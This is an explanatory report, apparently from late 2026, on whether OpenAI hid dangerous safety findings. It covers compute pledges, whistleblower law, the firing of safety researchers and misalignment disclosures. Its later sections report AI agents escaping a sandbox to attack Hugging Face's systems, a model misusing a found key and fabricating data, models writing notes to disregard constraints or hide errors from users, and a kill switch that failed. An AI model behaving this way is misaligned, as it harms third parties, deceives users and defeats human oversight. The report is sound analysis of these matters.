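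Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to Hacktron that it was "pretty sad" that the firm's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit research group, told OpenAI of a flaw that let an attacker who had already compromised someone's device read all that person's ChatGPT conversations. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had previously patched one of its apps by encrypting the conversations stored in it. Patrick Wardle of Objective-See said that the new report languished in OpenAI's official programme for reporting flaws until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

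Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on flaws independent researchers brought to it. Wardle's account contradicts him, at least about the official programme. Hacktron's account is weaker evidence of delay, because Stuckey's message shows that he was annoyed, but he may still have closed the hole quickly.

### A thief getting in and a model getting out

The warnings of 2024 mostly concerned people who might steal OpenAI's models or secrets, but in 2026 the models themselves carried out attacks without anyone instructing them to. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) called the attacks a failure of "safeguards and containment". In a letter of 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) accused OpenAI, and the makers of outside software it relied on, of "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". A sandbox is a sealed-off computer environment where testers can let a model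 act without affecting anything outside.

A company can be good at preventing theft of its models and bad at containing them. It might keep a model's files on an encrypted server that only five people can open, but test the model on a machine with an unguarded internet connection. Or it might run the model in a sealed sandbox but give hundreds of engineers access to the files, and any of them could steal a copy.

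Software updates close holes that a hacker or a model could use, and monitoring for unusual traffic may catch either. Protecting against both also depends on managers who act when staff report a problem. The 2026 emails therefore make it more believable that security was a low priority when Saunders and Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI, though much could have changed in the two years after they left.

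The escapes are not evidence of the Chinese spying Aschenbrenner feared, because the models left their sandboxes by themselves. The escapes also do not show that anyone used the vulnerabilities Saunders described. Most of the critics of 2024 did not predict an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so it does not prove that they were right about everything.

Saunders came closest to making it. He told the senators that no one knew how to ensure that AGI systems would be safe and controlled, and that future systems might "hide misbehavior until deployed". His warning was about the models rather than thieves, but it was very general. OpenAI had published much the same concern 14 months earlier, when it announced a team to work on the problem.

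Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years before the incidents, so he was giving an outsider's opinion when he told the Times that the company seemed to have had "very bad security" and "sloppy model training practices". He said other AI companies were not much better, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems.

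### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wrote that it had no way to control an AI system much smarter than people or prevent it from "going rogue". It warned that such a system could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. The later complaints were about how little OpenAI did to address the danger it had publicly described.

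OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a person, to do much of the work. The team would test its methods by deliberately training badly behaved models and seeing whether the methods caught them. This work requires compute, the processing power of specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date".

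The announcement contains two versions of the promise. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI dedicated 20 per cent of the compute "we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it added "over the next four years" after those words and promised the compute to the wider problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The words "to date" suggest that the pledge covered only the chips OpenAI already had or had ordered in July 2023. But the South China Morning Post described it as 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include compute bought later.

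It was also unclear how the computing power would be spread over the four years. A source familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody had explained to the team whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips for each of the next four years. A chip-year is one chip running for one year. The last row of the table also assumes that OpenAI doubles its number of chips every year.

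| Reading of the pledge | Chips in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the secured chips each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% of the secured chips each year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2% for three years, then the balance of the 5% version | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 20% of all chips as the company grows | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 |

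*Illustrative figures, not OpenAI's.*

OpenAI closed the team after about ten months. By then, the company would have owed the team about 1,670 chip-years if the pledge meant 20 per cent a year, but only about 170 if it meant 2 per cent at first. If the team had received 170 chip-years, that could have been all it was due or only a tenth, depending on what the pledge meant.

### The refused requests

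About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set each team's regular allocation every quarter, and Superalignment's was far smaller than the pledge suggested. Researchers could ask for more between allocations, but the sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

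OpenAI refused requests from Superalignment while the team's total was still far below the promised share. The refusals alone don't prove neglect, because chips are scarce at an AI company and OpenAI may have refused product teams just as often. Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused other teams, but it had made no published promise to them.

Researchers need time to learn from one experiment before they design the next, so providing most of the chips in the fourth year would have been a strange plan for a problem OpenAI wanted to solve within four years. OpenAI could argue that this was always its plan, but then it could easily have told the team so when members asked for more chips.

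Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote on X on 17 May 2024 that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also complained that the team lacked enough say over the company's work, and that his disagreements with its leaders had reached a "breaking point". Leike later joined Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. As head of the team, he knew first-hand what it had asked for and received. His statement that it "sometimes" struggled is milder than the anonymous sources' claim that OpenAI never delivered, but both could be true.

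Saunders, who was on the team until February 2024, supported him under oath, telling the Senate that its leaders and many key researchers resigned after "struggling to get the resources they needed". The shortage of compute is one of the better-supported complaints against OpenAI, because the team's leader, Saunders and several anonymous sources all described it. None of them claimed that the company had hidden a dangerous result.

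Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after Altman's brief removal in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, took no part in the team's work afterwards, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning. If so, the boardroom fight doesn't explain the shortage, because OpenAI was already failing to provide what it had promised when its chief scientist was asking for it.

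The team still managed some research, and in December 2023 it published a paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face with AI smarter than themselves. A source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody can tell whether those ideas would have worked or helped to prevent the escapes of 2026.

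Altman and Brockman replied on X, thanking Leike for his work and saying that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. There is a good case for this, because researchers can observe the faults of a real model and may waste years studying those of a hypothetical one. But the approach depends on careful testing, and OpenAI had just compressed its final Preparedness tests of GPT-4o into about a week.

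### Two teams closed in one year

According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported on the day Leike posted his criticism that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into broader research efforts. The company reassigned the roughly 25 people left on the team.

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years and that the company was disbanding the team he led, AGI Readiness. The team studied how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI. Meyer reported that OpenAI distributed the team's members among other teams, with its economists going to work under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Cunningham later complained of limits on publishing economic research.

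In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI, and that the outside world wasn't either. His opinion deserves weight because he had led the team responsible for studying readiness, but he was talking about AI that did not yet exist. He also thought OpenAI's leaders would not find his statement controversial. If he was right, they privately accepted that the company was unprepared.

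OpenAI's best defence against the charge of neglect is that it spread safety work across the company. In July 2023 it wrote that it expected "many teams" to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and that the new team's work added to its existing work on making ChatGPT and other current models safer. The second version of the pledge also promised the compute to superintelligence alignment rather than to the team. On that reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, and chips that other teams use for the same research would count.

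There is some evidence for this defence. Goldman reported in May 2024 that many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety, and Gretchen Krueger, who had just resigned, wrote that colleagues were still developing the Preparedness Framework. In 2026, Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety. But Meyer reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024. Both can be true, since a large group can lose half its members and still number in the dozens. The figures are hard to compare because "safety staff" may include both people who filter abusive messages and people who study how to control superhuman AI.

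Spreading safety researchers across teams has advantages, because a researcher who works beside the people training a model can get them to change it, while a separate team may write papers those people never read. But it also makes neglect harder to see. The members of the Superalignment team knew how many chips they had and could compare that number with the pledge. Once those 25 people had moved to several other teams, each might notice a shortage in one project, but none could add up the total.

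OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since spent on superintelligence alignment. Brundage listed the difficulty of making credible commitments and verifying safety among the reasons AI companies cut corners. A company gains little by keeping a promise like this one if customers and rivals cannot tell whether it has done so, and it can use the chips for a product instead.

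## Could former staff have revealed a hidden finding?

No former employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind has publicly identified a dangerous test result and shown that managers hid it. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone who knew of such a result would have spoken up. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose a lot of money if they kept the right to criticise it. Anyone who reveals one of its confidential test results still risks a lawsuit, and until 2026 the law gave them little protection.

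### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He told a journalist at Vox about the terms, and OpenAI backed down in May 2024 after press coverage.

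These agreements may explain why former staff revealed so little before that date. But if the agreements had been the main reason a dangerous result stayed secret, former staff could have revealed it that summer. Instead, they described hurried tests, weak security and a shortage of computing power.

OpenAI did not, however, release anyone from the duty of confidentiality, which covers information rather than criticism. The Right to Warn letter, published in June, still complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". After May 2024, a former tester could safely criticise OpenAI for rushing a launch, but not reveal that the model had scored 80 per cent on a secret biology test. OpenAI's concession therefore made it much easier to complain about a weak process than to reveal a suppressed finding.

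She could still have said that she had seen a result that contradicted a published system card, without giving the score or describing the test. That would have told competitors almost nothing. None of the named critics said this, which counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, although a careful lawyer might have advised against saying even that much because the existence of the result would also be confidential.

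In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, that OpenAI's agreements with staff unlawfully discouraged them from reporting to regulators. The complaint did not reveal a hidden test result. But if the whistleblowers were right, OpenAI had obstructed one of the few official routes by which such a result could have come out.

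### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws did not help the signatories of the June letter, because the risks they feared did not yet involve illegal conduct.

In the invented Heron case, the chief executive approves a system card that contradicts the biology results. A tester who wanted to report this in 2024 would first have needed to find a law that the system card broke. She might have argued that the company had deceived its investors or customers, but she would have been risking her career on that argument.

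California's frontier AI law, SB 53, strengthened her position when it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Heron system card itself could now be illegal. Developers also may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Those employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

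The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The tester who ran the Heron trial would probably qualify. An engineer on the product team who came across her figures in a shared folder might not, although California's general whistleblower law could help him if the company had broken the law.

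The risk also has to be very large. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An unpublished result showing that a chatbot deepened some users' delusions would probably not qualify, even if many people came to harm in separate incidents. The law also doesn't protect an employee who takes a result straight to a newspaper.

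A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Six senators, three from each party, introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law in connection with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second category matters most for hidden findings, because the tester would not have to show that anyone had broken a law. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model, which was Aschenbrenner's complaint.

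Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. If the company punished the employee for reporting, the employee could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include the employee's old job, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's, could waive these rights.

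A dismissed employee usually has the most trouble proving the company's motive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The federal bill borrows its burden of proof from aviation whistleblower law. An employee has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

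The bill has support but has not become law. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Its main sponsor, Republican senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

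*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change what California's law requires. As introduced in July 2026, it would have put state frontier safety laws under federal control, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a report that one of the bill's authors was redrafting it to override only less strict state laws.

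### Why schedules come out before scores

Even if no contract or fear of dismissal kept staff quiet, the public would hear more about rushed tests than about hidden results, because far more people see the rush. Everyone working on a launch knows the date and can see colleagues staying late. A model's score on a biology test might reach only the people who ran the test, the Safety Advisory Group and a few executives. Managers who wanted to suppress the score would have a reason to keep that group small.

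Suppose a hypothetical company rushes a launch and also hides a result. Two hundred employees experience the rush, ten know about the result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going public with what they know. On average, ten people would complain about the rush, but there would be a 60 per cent chance that nobody revealed the result. In that case, a reader who relied on the complaints would conclude that the company had only rushed the launch.

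The ten also risk more by speaking. A former employee can describe a seven-day schedule without disclosing technical secrets, while a test result may reveal how the company measures its models and how capable those models are. Because so few people know the result, the company could also work out who had talked. If these worries cut each person's chance of speaking from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that nobody reveals the result rises to about 90 per cent.

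Some of the ten may have helped to suppress the finding, and they would be confessing to their own misconduct.

The large number of complaints about process is therefore good evidence of weak processes and only weak evidence that hidden findings are rare.

### How far silence lowers the probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the silence should count as evidence. The figures here are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for OpenAI.

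Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a company has suppressed a dangerous finding. If it has, ten people know, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of saying so in public. If it has not, nobody makes a false accusation.

Out of 1,000 companies like this, 300 would have a hidden finding and 700 would not. The chance that all ten people stay silent is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the finding would stay hidden at about 105 of the 300 companies. The 700 companies without one would have nothing to reveal. An outsider would therefore hear nothing from 805 companies, of which 105 have a hidden finding, so silence lowers the probability of a hidden finding from 30 per cent to about 13 per cent.

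In general, if *p* is the probability at the start, *n* the number of people who know, and *q* each person's chance of speaking, the probability after silence is

*p*(1 − *q*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *q*)^*n* + 1 − *p*]

If each person has only a 3 per cent chance of speaking, about 221 of the 300 guilty companies keep their secret. The probability then falls only to 24 per cent, because silence from people who would rarely speak anyway is very weak evidence that a company is hiding nothing.

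The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, which is unrealistic when they all work for the same employer. If the company fires a colleague for talking to an outsider, all ten hear about it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an event like this frightens everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 20 per cent chance of speaking. The average chance per person is still 10 per cent, but the chance that all ten stay silent rises from 35 per cent to 55 per cent.

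| People who know | Each person's chance of speaking | Chance that all stay silent about a real finding | Probability of a hidden finding after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10%, independently | 35% | 13% |
| 10 | 3%, independently | 74% | 24% |
| 10 | 10% on average, with shared fear | 55% | 19% |
| 50 | 10%, independently | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 10% on average, with shared fear | 50% | 18% |

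*Illustrative figures, calculated from a starting probability of 30 per cent.*

The last two rows bear on the common argument that too many people would have to keep the secret. If people decide independently whether to speak, raising the number who know from 10 to 50 almost rules out a hidden finding. If they share a fear of speaking, the same increase lowers the probability only from 19 per cent to 18, because that fear can keep 50 people quiet as well as 10.

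OpenAI's history gives mixed evidence of how often its staff reveal internal information. The disputed persuasion rating for GPT-4o was an internal result that a company might want to keep quiet, yet it reached the press within five months of the launch, despite the confidentiality agreements. Staff also gave reporters emails warning about security that were sent before the 2026 attacks.

The break-in of early 2023 suggests that staff can also keep a secret for a long time, since the first press report came 15 months after the company meeting about it. If 300 people had been at that meeting, and each had independently had a 1 per cent chance a year of telling a reporter, the secret would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting one year. Either each person's chance was much lower, or they had a shared reason to stay quiet. They may have thought that a hacker reading an internal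 forum wasn't worth the risk of calling a journalist, though they might have taken that risk over a model that could help make a pathogen.

These examples also leave out any secret that nobody has revealed, so they probably make OpenAI's staff look more talkative than they are.

### The man who oversaw the safety reports

David Robinson was well placed to know about a hidden finding, so his silence about one can be more informative than that of many people who saw little. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, The Indian Express reported. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

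He criticized OpenAI's process. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Financial Express quotes his view that AI laboratories should be run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

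Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that the former employee cited the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. He thought changing the company's thinking from within was nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast.

In the passages these news organisations quoted, Robinson does not claim that OpenAI withheld a test result or misdescribed one in a safety report. This is some of the best evidence against suppression, because he was responsible for those reports and was willing to attack his former employer under his own name.

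Robinson's silence does not prove that the reports were complete. He could have reported only what the testers and executives sent him. He was also still bound to keep OpenAI's secrets, and calling the safety reports false would have meant accusing his own work. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that he would have known of a suppressed finding, and a 50 per cent chance that he would have said so if he did. His silence would then lower the probability that a finding was suppressed from, say, 30 per cent to 23 per cent.

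OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. Others were sceptical of Robinson himself. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a comment proposing that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how much equity they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know, but a former employee who still holds OpenAI shares loses money if his criticism damages the company, so he has a reason to say less than he knows.

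### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The three had been trying to preserve this way of supervising AI, and feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody could read it.

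*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak.

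Security staff called the three researchers in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, as the suspected leaker, and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on the encrypted app Signal. Some had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

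| Researcher | Reason given, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack; disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job; disappearing messages are basic security practice |
| Mikita Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations; disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal, and he had removed company secrets from it |
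| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

All three deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote on X that he had received no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

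On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. The blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes its recommendations. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its recent promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess" what the company allows. They did not accuse OpenAI of hiding a dangerous test result.

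OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping its models open to monitoring. The company later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, that its use was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company did not object to Wang's access to the email itself.

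Some evidence supports OpenAI's denial. The article in The Information gave the company a reason to look for a leak, whatever the researchers had been saying about safety. OpenAI had also tolerated much open criticism from them. According to The Standard, Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. He lost his job less than three weeks later, but by then the leak investigation had begun.

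The researchers' account is more specific than OpenAI's, and the company has published nothing that contradicts its details. According to 凤凰网, Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. But he thought it was crucial what type of information they had allegedly mishandled. If one of them sent Greenblatt the design of an unreleased model, most companies would have fired that person. But if they only discussed an OpenAI-approved proposal on an unapproved app, dismissal looks like a pretext or a serious overreaction. The messages might have shown which it was, but some of them have disappeared.

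Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the case shows that a trade secret can be hard to separate from a safety warning. Information about a design that hides more of a model's reasoning is commercially valuable, and outsiders could also learn from it that the model will be harder to supervise. An employee who revealed it to warn the public would break the same rule as one who sold it to a competitor. Anthropic guards this kind of information too, and excluded its models' designs when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in October.

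Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly have helped the three researchers. Both protect reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, but neither lists outside research groups such as METR. The researchers had also raised their worries internally, which could count as protected reporting, but they would have had to show that the worries concerned a specific danger and contributed to their dismissal.

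The firings may also make OpenAI's staff more reluctant to talk, which could create the shared fear described in the Bayesian example. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are in a dispute with the company, but staff could become more cautious even without believing that OpenAI retaliated, because three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with an outside researcher and nobody has explained exactly what they did wrong.

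This new fear can't explain why nobody revealed a hidden finding in 2024 or 2025. At that time, the only example staff had was Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He said he had just shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed. By then, OpenAI had run a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. Outside assessors' careers don't depend on OpenAI, so they may be freer than employees to report a bad result. But they too need the company's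 permission to publish what they learn in confidence, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

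## Do developers publish damaging findings about their own models?

OpenAI has published a good deal of damaging information about itself, including facts that no outsider could have discovered. But several of its models' worst actions in 2026 became public only because others announced them, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its published reports do not cover every case it knows about.

### Bad results that OpenAI announced itself

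Misalignment is the industry's word for an AI system acting against the intentions of the people who build or use it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which had tested GPT-4o for scheming, and OpenAI published a joint study of deception by AI models and the models' awareness of being tested. A year later, OpenAI cited its research on scheming in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* as an example of how it made findings of misalignment public.

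In July 2026, OpenAI described a failure in a model it had not released. Two months earlier, it had announced that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. In the July statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company admitted that limited internal use had revealed "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured". The admission reflected badly on OpenAI's tests as well as on the model. Outsiders had no access to the model, so OpenAI could probably have kept the problem to itself.

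OpenAI released six more reports with the framework of 16 September 2026. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, describes a model that used, without permission, a programming key it had found online. When it failed to get the figures it needed, it made them up. Another model inserted instructions into its own notes, including one to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such notes. During development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself reminders to hide errors from users.

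According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered at least three of these cases on 25 May, the GPT-5.6 Sol case on 9 July and the 27 notes on 9 August. It published them 114, 69 and 38 days later, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by late August, so its users waited at least three weeks to learn that a version of the model had written itself reminders to deceive them. However, OpenAI had seen this behaviour in training and may have removed it before the release.

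OpenAI warned that the six cases it reported should not be used to judge how often misalignment occurs, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. It also said the cases were not a full account of what it knew or a guide to how severe the incidents could be. OpenAI was honest to say so, but readers can't tell whether the unpublished cases are milder or worse.

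Some alarming results are also good advertising. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched on 3 September, got a perfect score on a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Publishing such a score reveals a danger, but it also tells customers that the product is very capable. A report that a model lies to its users has no such benefit, so it is better evidence that the developer is willing to publish damaging findings.

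In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Shelving a product costs far more than disclosing its test results, so the decision suggests that bad results do reach OpenAI's leaders and sometimes change their plans. It is weaker evidence of openness, because the public heard about it through a newspaper.

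OpenAI has distinguished between publishing a model's tendencies and publishing what the model has done. In early September it wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. A property might be how often a model lies in a laboratory test, while an incident might involve another organisation's computers and attract the attention of lawyers, customers and police. A company has more reason to keep quiet about incidents, so publishing them is a harder test of its candour.

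### The attack that Hugging Face announced first

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards switched off, to measure what its models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but they got out and worked together.

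Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the company that day. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

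Once OpenAI had made the connection, it quickly told the victim and the public. Martin's article, first published in the New York Times, gives a less favourable account, in which OpenAI learned of the hack only when Hugging Face informed it weeks later. This account is hard to reconcile with the dates, because only ten days passed between the first break-in and OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face's public notice also shows that the company did not yet know whom to inform.

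But OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The company admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using a message board during the same kind of evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, and two weeks later the agents attacked Hugging Face.

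These facts come close to a suppressed finding. Staff had observed specific, dangerous behaviour, and nobody outside the company heard about it at the time. But OpenAI maintains that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. If so, internal reporting failed, and the second condition for suppression is not met. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for this. A message sent to those leaders on 27 June, if one exists, would contradict OpenAI's account. The replies to the two employees who had already warned executives about poor monitoring might also contradict it.

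By publishing the June decision, OpenAI gave its critics one of their best examples of carelessness. Axios reported it the same day in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No outsider could have discovered what an on-call employee advised on a Saturday in June. But OpenAI was under great pressure by then, and the victim had already gone to law enforcement. Its report is better evidence of what it will admit after someone else has exposed an attack than of what it would volunteer about one that nobody had noticed.

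### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI also let three outsiders study the agents: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

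They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by looking for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 that it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board.

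The change made the inquiry more reliable, because a company has less room to leave out the worst documents when it runs a simple search than when it chooses each one. The investigators also took 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. This check would have exposed a large group of missing transcripts, but not messages that OpenAI had removed before handing over the board. The investigators saw no sign that it had removed any.

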